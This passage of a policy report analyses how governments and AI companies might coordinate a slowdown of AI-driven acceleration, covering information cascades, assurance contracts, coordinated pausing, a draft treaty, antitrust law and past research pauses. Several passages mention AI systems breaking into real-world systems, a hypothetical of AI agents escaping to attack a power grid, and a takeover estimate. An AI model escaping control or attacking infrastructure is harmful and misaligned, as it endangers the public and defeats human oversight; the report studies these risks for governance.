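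The most basic objection is that no existing body could declare an AI emergency and have both American and Chinese developers accept it. A group of experts could appoint itself, as the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* did with its Doomsday Clock, which it has used since 1947 to show how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. The clock gets plenty of attention, but no government has promised to act when it moves. A panel with seats for both countries might earn more trust, though each country would probably want a veto, which would make declarations rare.

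An AI panel would need far fewer countries to agree than the WHO's regulations did, because only a few have frontier developers. But countries asked for a revision of the old health regulations in 1995 and finished it only in 2005, even though health officials had a century and a half of experience with international rules on disease. By then, the SARS epidemic had shown how badly countries needed the revision.

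## Keeping governments from copying one another's mistakes

Until an international panel exists, each government has to decide for itself whether to act on warnings about AI-driven acceleration. Governments seldom decide at the same time, so most can see what others have done before deciding. But they usually can't see the evidence behind those decisions, because it is secret or nobody wrote it down.

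Two 1992 papers, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, show how a series of sensible decisions can go wrong. An information cascade begins when the earlier decisions outweigh anything a newcomer could have found out alone, so everyone from then on follows those decisions and ignores their own evidence.

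### How two decisions can settle all the rest

Suppose AI-driven acceleration is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and governments want to restrict AI only if the acceleration is dangerous. Each government has its own evidence, which is right 70 percent of the time. The governments decide one after another, and a government whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first government decides using only its own evidence. Suppose it restricts AI. If the second government's evidence is also alarming, it does the same. If its evidence is reassuring, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and it tosses a coin. Suppose the second government restricts AI too.

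The third government knows that the first saw alarming evidence and that the second either did too or tossed a coin. That puts the probability of danger at 75 percent. If the third government's own evidence is reassuring, the probability falls to 57 percent, which is still more than half, so it restricts AI anyway. Because the third government would have restricted AI whatever its evidence was, the fourth learns nothing from that decision and is in the same position, as is every later government.

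The first two governments both choose wrongly 19.5 percent of the time. Either both have misleading evidence (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), or only the first does and the coin toss leads the second to follow it (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105). They both choose correctly 59.5 percent of the time. Otherwise they differ, and the third government starts afresh. The chance that the governments eventually settle on the wrong action is therefore

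0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25 percent.

If 21 governments instead pooled their evidence and followed the majority, they would be wrong only 2.6 percent of the time. Each government in a cascade has good reason to follow the others, since doing so makes it right 75 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if it decided alone. But following hides its own evidence from the governments that decide later.

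### Cascades of inaction

Governments can also copy one another in doing nothing. With AI this may be the more likely mistake, because a government with balanced evidence will probably wait instead of tossing a coin. If we change only this in the example, a single decision to wait can start a cascade. When the first government waits, a second with alarming evidence considers the overall evidence balanced and waits too, as does every government after it. With this change, governments all fail to act on a real danger 38 percent of the time and all act on a false alarm 11 percent of the time.

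Inaction is also harder to interpret than action, because a government that hasn't restricted AI may have studied the evidence and found it reassuring, or may not have studied it at all.

Cascades are fragile, though, because they rest on so little evidence. In the first example, the probability of danger stays at 75 percent however many governments follow the first two. Suppose a monitor then publishes a reassuring report that is no more reliable than one government's own evidence. The probability falls to 57 percent, whether the cascade includes three governments or 100, and the next government goes back to relying on its own evidence.

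This assumes that governments realise how little the crowd knows. In *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, Eyster and Rabin (2010) study people who mistakenly think that everyone before them relied only on their own evidence. They treat 100 matching decisions as 100 separate pieces of evidence and can become almost certain of something false, so one report would do little to change their minds.

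### What people and governments have done

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) describes an experiment that produced cascades. Students had to guess which of two urns the experimenters were using. One held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held two dark and one light. Each student privately saw one ball drawn from the urn and announced a guess after hearing the earlier ones. The ball pointed to the right urn two thirds of the time. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses made one possible, and some cascades settled on the wrong urn. Students earned $2 for a correct guess and nothing for agreeing with one another, so a financial reason to match can't explain the result.

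Later experiments suggest that people follow others less readily than the theory predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 experiments and found that the average participant went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong were above two to one. In the example above, the odds that the third government's evidence is wrong are only about 1.3 to one. Governments that behave like these participants would start fewer cascades, and each government's decision would reveal more about what it knew.

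The best-known study of governments copying one another in an emergency is *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, by Sebhatu and colleagues (2020). It examines when the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted five kinds of restriction, such as closing schools and cancelling public events. Almost 80 percent adopted them within the same two weeks in March 2020, although the countries differed widely in number of cases, share of old people and hospital capacity. Earlier adoption by other countries, especially nearby ones, predicted a government's decision better than its own situation did. Stronger democracies were slower to act but more responsive to other countries.

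This is good evidence that governments influenced one another, but not that they were in a cascade. They had all seen Italy's hospitals fill up, and the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic during those same two weeks. A government may also have closed its schools because voters would blame it for being the exception. Herding, shared evidence and a wish to match can all produce the same wave of decisions, but they differ in other ways:

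| | Herding | Shared evidence | Wish to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why do governments act alike? | They infer the facts from earlier decisions | They saw the same reports and incidents | They gain by acting together |
| What if they couldn't see each other's decisions? | Some would decide differently | They would still act alike | They would have to guess what others will do |
| What if contrary evidence appeared? | A little could reverse them | They would change if it outweighed the old evidence | They might carry on while they expected others to |
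| What would reduce mistakes? | Revealing each government's evidence | Finding independent evidence | Agreeing on a better joint action |

Wanting to match what others do isn't a mistake in a stag hunt. A government may be wise to join a slowdown because its neighbours have joined, even if their decisions provide no evidence about the danger.

### How governments reacted in autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, nine days after Amodei's essay, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could verify compliance and "convene states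 when capability thresholds are crossed". The statement doesn't specify any thresholds and, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out, doesn't propose a slowdown outright. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) welcomed the proposed institution on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI, but wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

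The twenty countries and the Commission had much of the same evidence, so their 21 judgements were not fully separate. The statement cites AI systems that broke into real-world systems and warnings from scientists and executives, which every signatory could read about. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said he had launched the initiative in response to concerns from AI company representatives.

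Some signatories also wanted to act together. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, argued that safeguards require international cooperation because the risks cross borders, and he wanted to "bring more countries along" (CNA, *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*). Some governments may also have signed because others did, but the first 22 names appeared together, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell who agreed first or whether anyone signed against their own experts' advice.

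President Trump had rejected a slowdown a week earlier. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the United States was leading China and would keep leading. It was his third attack on safety rules in three days. He had favoured AI since returning to office (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He also called the companies' concerns "a hoax" and said that robots were not going to take over the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. So he disputed both the danger and the wisdom of letting China catch up. He gave his own reasons and did not cite any other government's restraint as evidence that AI was safe.

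China objected mainly to Amodei's proposal to keep advanced chips away from China. On the same day, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

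But Chinese officials did not deny that AI was dangerous. The day after Amodei's essay, Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, published his own, warning that American AI's ability to find security flaws on a large scale put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Xi Jinping had already devoted a speech to global AI governance in July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Washington and Beijing both responded within two days and largely repeated their earlier positions, so their responses are hard to explain as imitation. Later that month they agreed to hold talks on AI.

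Their refusal could still have influenced others. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing from the list on 21 September. A smaller country might have concluded that the governments with the best evidence saw little danger. It would have been wrong about at least France and Britain. President Macron convened his own meeting on AI risks in November, and Britain's government published a warning at the end of that month.

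Macron's meeting on 9 November produced a declaration on AI safety, the Paris call. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan lists six countries that signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Five of them had already signed in September. According to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*, the leaders of Britain and Japan and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but their countries are not on that list. If a cascade had been spreading, more new countries would probably have joined, but this is only weak evidence against one because fewer governments attended and the text was different.

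A historian trying to show that a government imitated others would need an assessment that the government made before it saw their decisions, and a later decision that went against it. The September statements contain no such assessments. The public record shows what the governments had all seen and the reasons they gave, but not what each would have done alone.

### Getting each government's own evidence into the open

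The most direct remedy is for national institutes to assess the danger at the same time. Each would record its verdict before seeing the others', perhaps using the same kind of digital fingerprint that could seal developers' data. All would then publish on the same day, so governments could decide in any order without hiding what they knew.

How much this helps depends on how independent the assessments are. The 2.6 percent error rate requires 21 separate pieces of evidence. If all 21 governments rely on one report that is right 70 percent of the time, their majority is wrong 30 percent of the time. If they rely on three independent reports of the same accuracy, with seven governments using each, the majority is wrong 22 percent of the time, which is hardly better than a cascade. After METR's November assessment of Anthropic, much of the world's evidence about acceleration came close to being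 a single report.

Independent institutes in several countries would help for that reason. Singapore, Britain and Japan already have them. At Macron's meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Institutes that use different methods are less likely to make the same error, as long as they answer the same question. But an institute without access to the companies will have to use the same public material as everyone else, however good its staff.

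Governments that decide one at a time can still publish their evidence with each decision. Even a sentence such as "our own tests were reassuring, but we joined because our allies did" would stop later governments from counting that decision as another alarming result. Signatories of the Paris call said they would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, but Libnanews notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Governments would also be tempted to choose evidence that justified decisions they had already made, so their experts should write down a probability before the government decides.

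When governments have to speak in turn, the order matters. In capital cases, the ancient Jewish high court had its junior judges speak first so that they wouldn't defer to their seniors. For AI, the first speakers could be the countries with no frontier AI company to protect and little to fear from the United States or China.

Suppose the US government's evidence is right 80 percent of the time and every other government's is right 70 percent of the time. If the United States announces its decision first, that decision outweighs any other government's evidence, so the rest follow it and are wrong 20 percent of the time. If it goes third, the governments after it are wrong only about 14 percent of the time, because the first two have revealed some of their evidence and the United States can still overrule them. But the United States would have to keep its opinion to itself until its turn,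 and in September its president gave his opinion a week before the other leaders published theirs.

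## Conditional commitments that turn a signal into a joint slowdown

When developers and governments publish their evidence, each learns what the others know but still has to guess what they will do. Promises that depend on one another can reduce the guesswork. An assurance contract binds its signers only if enough of them sign. In crowdfunding, for example, backers pay only if total pledges reach the target.

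Many treaties are conditional in the same way. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries, together using two thirds of the world's ozone-destroying chemicals, had ratified it. The nuclear test ban treaty, which still isn't in force, needs all 44 countries on a list to ratify it.

Without a contract, a developer that slows down falls behind if too few others join, which is why the threshold for slowing is (k − 1)/n. Under a contract that everyone can check and enforce, nobody slows until the quorum is complete, so a developer avoids that loss and can sign as soon as it thinks θ is above 0. The quorum still matters because some developers may not want a slowdown. The last column of this table assumes that each of five developers is 90 percent likely to want one, independently of the others.

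| Quorum, out of five | Threshold without a contract | Chance that enough developers want to sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 59% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 99% |

A developer that expects the contract to fail has no strong reason to sign it, since it would get nothing whether or not it signs. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed that the organiser pay signers a small bonus if the quorum isn't met, which makes signing worthwhile even for a developer that expects failure.

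### Free riding

In the threshold formula, slowing is equally worthwhile whether a developer completes the quorum or joins after others have met it. Suppose instead that a slowdown by at least three of the five raises every developer's payoff by 10, including any that race, and that slowing lowers each participant's payoff by 3. A developer then gains 7 by signing if exactly two others sign, but loses 3 by signing if three others do, because it would get the 10 anyway.

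If the five decide separately and are equally likely to sign, the two incentives balance when each has about a 69 percent chance of signing. The contract then misses its quorum about 17 percent of the time, even though all five want it to succeed.

A quorum of five would prevent this, because no developer could get the 10 without signing. But it would also give each developer a veto.

Penalties for outsiders make it easier to keep the quorum low. If chip makers refused to supply developers outside the contract, and this lowered an outsider's payoff by more than 3, a developer would do better by signing even after three others had signed. The contract could also require more restraint from every signer as their number grows, so that a fourth signature would lead the first three to slow down further. It could also require particular developers, such as the leader, to sign.

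### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme for AI companies in 2023 in which one failed test by one developer leads all of them to pause:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and stops publishing related research.
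3. The developer, an auditor or a regulator notifies the other developers, who also pause work on similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume work once they reach a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the threshold for pausing.

The scheme has four versions:

| Version | Who runs the tests? | Who enforces the pause? | Who decides when it ends? |
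|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer |
| Contract among developers | An auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator, with fines | The regulator |

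Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor especially promising, because it would be more reliable than public pressure and quicker to arrange than a law. In the long run they want a legal requirement.

They do not specify how dangerous a model must be to fail, or which models count as similar. The missing threshold matters a great deal when a single failure stops everyone. If developers together test 20 safe models a year, and each has a 5 percent chance of failing by mistake, there is a 64 percent chance of at least one needless pause that year.

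A leading developer might also trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, or a trailing one might do so to catch up. If companies kept improving their algorithms during a pause, capabilities could jump when training resumed. A developer that values its lead more than the contractual penalty can ignore the pause and pay. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue and having cloud companies cut off computing power during a pause.

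A pause in response to AI-driven acceleration would need a trigger other than a failed test, because acceleration is a rate of progress rather than a capability of one model. The trigger could be a monitor's verdict. The pause would also have to limit companies' use of their existing models for research, which isn't on Alaga and Schuett's list of activities to stop.

### A treaty without a trigger

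*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (published in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI), proposes a treaty whose limits apply as soon as it takes effect, rather than after a warning sign. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and that limit. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so frontier training would stop immediately.

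The treaty also restricts research on algorithms. That makes it better suited to AI-driven acceleration than a limit on computing power alone, since METR found that growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration at Anthropic. But it's far harder for inspectors to tell what a researcher is working on than to count chips.

To verify compliance, member countries would trace existing chips through sales records, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

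The United States and China would lead the coalition and initially make up its governing council. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years. The two countries could therefore start alone, but they would soon have to deal with free riders. The coalition would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could impose economic sanctions on those that refused to join.

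Sanctions would be less effective against the United States or China. If one of them cheated, the other's most credible response would be to resume development, so each would need to detect cheating quickly enough to catch up.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist. Governments unwilling to stop now could sign a similar treaty that takes effect only when a monitor issues an agreed verdict. They would have to start tracking chips beforehand, because inspectors couldn't find hidden ones at short notice.

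### What the companies promised in September

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes these steps as escalating.

Companies made firm promises only about the first step, admitting evaluators. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else, and Altman wrote that OpenAI would do the same, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). A company loses little by admitting evaluators first, because they don't slow anyone down, and they make a later slowdown easier to check.

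At the second step, a company would need to know what its rivals will do. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay without setting a pace, a level of acceleration at which to slow down, or a penalty for carrying on. A developer that didn't slow down would risk bad publicity, but rivals would find it hard to show that it had broken a promise.

### Antitrust law

Six days after the essay, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the endorsements amounted to an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs also cite the employees' July statement as an early stage of the coordination. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. According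 to ETV Bharat, they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation, and that existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover such an agreement. The companies may face a conflict because the public statements that create common knowledge can also serve as evidence of an agreement.

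A conditional promise may carry legal risk even if nobody accepts it. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against the truck-rental company U-Haul. Its chairman had told investors on a public call that U-Haul would keep its higher prices for a while to see if its main competitor followed. The FTC called this an invitation to collude. "We will slow down if our rivals do" has a similar form, though a court might well judge a safety measure differently from a price rise.

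Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by early October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes current and former officials as sceptical that companies need an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any company with a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. A 2014 policy on sharing information about cyberattacks is a precedent, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development.

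Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower exemption. It would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* cites a Bloomberg report that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. Even if it passes, an exemption for sharing information wouldn't clearly cover an agreement to slow down.

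OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver. He may be right about those talks, which seem to have concerned safety measures rather than a joint slowdown. For a slowdown, Alaga and Schuett suggest that each company make its own agreement with an outside auditor, so that rivals needn't negotiate with each other. A law requiring all the companies to slow down would be safer still, because they would be obeying the government instead of agreeing among themselves.

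### What governments have agreed

On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord morally binding, but a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own rules, but those terms would not require the company to slow down.

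The United States and China held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the next exchange would take place "by November" and the Chinese government as saying "in November".

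US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and that a summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

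Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent didn't mention a separate session of the dialogue in his reported remarks, so it is unclear whether the promised exchange took place or whether the two governments count the leaders' own conversation as that exchange.

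The incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese power grid, a quick warning might stop Beijing from blaming the US government. But each country decides what to report, and a company that doubles its research speed without an accident may have nothing to report.

| Arrangement | What triggers a slowdown? | Who checks? | What happens to a defector? |
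|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing with a shared auditor | One model fails a test | The auditor | It may have to pay damages |
| Draft treaty | Nothing, because limits apply from the start | Inspectors and national intelligence agencies | Sanctions on countries that stay out, and probably renewed racing if a leading power cheats |
| Amodei's proposal, as endorsed | Not specified | Evaluators inside companies | Bad publicity |
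| White House accord | Nothing | Outside auditors | No legal penalty |
| US–China dialogue and channel | Nothing, though a serious incident should prompt an alert | Each government reports on itself | Neither government has announced a penalty |

### Slowing now to be able to brake later

A conditional commitment that takes effect only when acceleration becomes dangerous may come too late if nobody has built the means to carry it out. Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026 and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, made this case in lectures in November. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down when it matters most. He personally estimated the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but stressed that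 nobody can derive such a number from a model or past record.

His argument can support slowing down now even if today's systems aren't dangerous enough to justify it on their own. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that acceleration will become dangerous next year, and that a joint slowdown would then be worth 10. Slowing now loses 2 but raises the chance that inspectors and agreements will be ready in time from 20 to 90 percent. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.7 × 10 = 2.1, so slowing now is just worthwhile. If the chance of danger were 25 percent, the expected benefit would be 1.75, too little to justify slowing now.

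Slowing now is difficult because it also requires coordination. A developer that slows down alone gains little if its rivals don't use the time to prepare too. Much of the preparation can happen without a slowdown. Companies can admit evaluators and governments can start tracking chips while development continues at full speed. The case for slowing is strongest if the acceleration would otherwise leave too little time for this work. Countries took ten years to revise the International Health Regulations, but Christiano expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two.

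### Do the leading companies want protection from competition?

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an antitrust waiver and accused the companies of "asking for barriers to entry", according to NDTV Profit. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies also worried that a waiver would strengthen the largest firms. A July commentary, *The “Safety” Cartel*, points out that companies helping to set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor releases its model.

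These critics are right that companies could gain from a joint slowdown even if acceleration weren't dangerous, because they could spend less on training while customers keep paying. So a company's support for a slowdown is weak evidence that it believes in the danger. But the same incentive would make a joint slowdown easier to sustain if the danger is real.

The terms of an agreement would be better evidence of its purpose. An agreement meant to keep out competitors would impose costly tests on small companies and leave the leaders free to use their best unreleased models. One meant to reduce the danger would restrict the leaders first and exempt companies far behind them. Its terms would also be public and would not cover prices, and someone other than the companies would decide when to slow down and resume. The contract among developers in Alaga and Schuett's scheme lacks this last feature,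 because the developers decide together when the pause ends.

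## What happened when scientists tried to pause uncertain research

Nobody has seen a binding agreement to slow AI development in practice, but scientists in other fields have tried to hold back research they feared. They usually relied on something much weaker than a contract, such as a telegram, a letter in a journal or a funder's decision. Campaigners for an AI pause cite these cases. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute argued in an open letter that society had paused other dangerous technologies, including human cloning, germline editing and risky virus research.

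To compare the cases, we ask what people in each one knew about the danger, who had to agree to pause, and how they could see that the others had agreed. We also ask whether anyone defected and how the attempt ended.

### Fission papers, 1939–40

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject so that Nazi Germany wouldn't learn from them. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart pieced the story together from the participants' papers and interviews.

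Nobody knew whether a chain reaction would work. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, both thought they were being cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst. By mid-March their experiments suggested that each split atom released about two new neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

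Only a few groups had to agree, and most did. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's wish to delay the Columbia papers. A rival group in Washington promised to hold back its future results, and two prominent British physicists offered support. On 31 March Szilard's circle telegraphed Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, proposing that authors keep sending papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but that the journals wait to print them.

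Joliot refused. His group believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact. As far as the French knew, the only people behind it were two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics community. Fermi had written to Joliot in February without mentioning secrecy, and Weart thinks that a letter from Fermi or Niels Bohr supporting the plan would have been more convincing. An American press release had also wrongly reported that a Washington group had beaten the French to their result, so it looked to Joliot as if others were already publishing. If he alone held back, he might lose the credit and the money for his work on nuclear power.

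The French faced strategic uncertainty about whether the Americans were holding back. Their doubts were partly mistaken, since the Americans were doing so. On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The paper helped to start official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

The second attempt went better. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published a result that pointed towards plutonium, without realising that it mattered for bombs. Other physicists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked the journals to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Authors would keep the original date of their papers and get credit later. Within weeks American physicists were publishing hardly any sensitive work on fission, although the government had taken no part.

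Breit needed cooperation only from American journals and laboratories, and he could stop a paper even if its author didn't see the danger. Circumstances had also changed. Germany was defeating France, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote to Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

But the silence was a public signal. David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) how the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign journals early in 1942, partly to see how colleagues had responded to his discovery about uranium. He found no response, and noticed that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He correctly inferred from this that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. His letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had already reported on the British project.

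Breit's scheme also let American physicists keep working and share sensitive papers with a limited circle, so in this report's terms they were racing in secret rather than slowing down. An AI company that stops publishing its methods may be doing the same, whatever reason it gives.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that the risk was only potential and that there was little experimental evidence about it.

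Any laboratory with the technique could have ignored the letter, but it appeared in three leading journals, so every biologist who might run such an experiment knew that colleagues, editors and funders had read it too. Its signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the technique and were giving up some of their own experiments.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. After four days they concluded, though not unanimously, that recombinant DNA research should resume under strict rules, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, held its first meeting in San Francisco just as the conference ended. The NIH issued its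 guidelines in July 1976.

No clear breach of the moratorium ever came to light. The guidelines were breached, however, by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who admitted in 1977 that they had used a piece of carrier DNA the NIH had not yet certified. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978, as biologists came to think that most of the experiments were safer than they had feared.

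Historians are more critical of Asilomar than the popular account, in which scientists noticed a danger, stopped, and regulated themselves. Sheldon Krimsky, in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), and Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), point out that the organisers confined the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, which also worried the public. Most of the people who decided that the research could resume were scientists with an interest in doing it, and by writing their own rules they helped to keep Congress from writing stricter ones. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar*, a largely favourable look back after 25 years, still calls the participants "an elite group".

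The moratorium also came just before investors began funding recombinant DNA research. Berg and the other organisers wrote in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the techniques had no practical application yet. But *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one early experiment both alarmed scientists and encouraged entrepreneurs. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and investors founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Scientists making a similar request five years later would have had to persuade companies and their shareholders.

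### Bird flu and other dangerous viruses

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found mutations that let the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 kills many of the people it infects but rarely spreads from person to person, so the discovery raised fears of a man-made pandemic.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers, 40 in all according to MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) explain in *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* that they wanted time to describe the benefits and safety measures of the work, and to let governments review their policies. The reviews took longer than 60 days, and the pause lasted about six times as long as planned. The researchers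 ended it on 23 January 2013, when its aims had been met "in some countries" and were close to being met in others, according to their letter in CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*.

No one is known to have broken this pause either. Few laboratories could do the work, and the signatories were largely the people who would have to stop. An end date only 60 days away probably made it easier to sign. Once everyone had stopped, a researcher who resumed before governments had finished would have annoyed the officials who funded and licensed the work.

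The arrangement's weakness was that the researchers also decided when to end it. Kawaoka said that day that "the greater risk is not doing research", according to Live Science's *Controversial Bird Flu Research to Resume*. The pause stopped new experiments, but the two papers that had caused the alarm both appeared in journals during it.

The US government imposed the next pause, after accidents at federal laboratories in 2014 exposed staff to anthrax and contaminated a flu sample with H5N1. That October the White House halted new funding for research that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more infectious or deadly. Such work is a type of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The halt affected roughly 20 projects, about half of which the NIH later exempted. It did not require the researchers' agreement, but the White House could only ask researchers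 with private or foreign funding to pause too.

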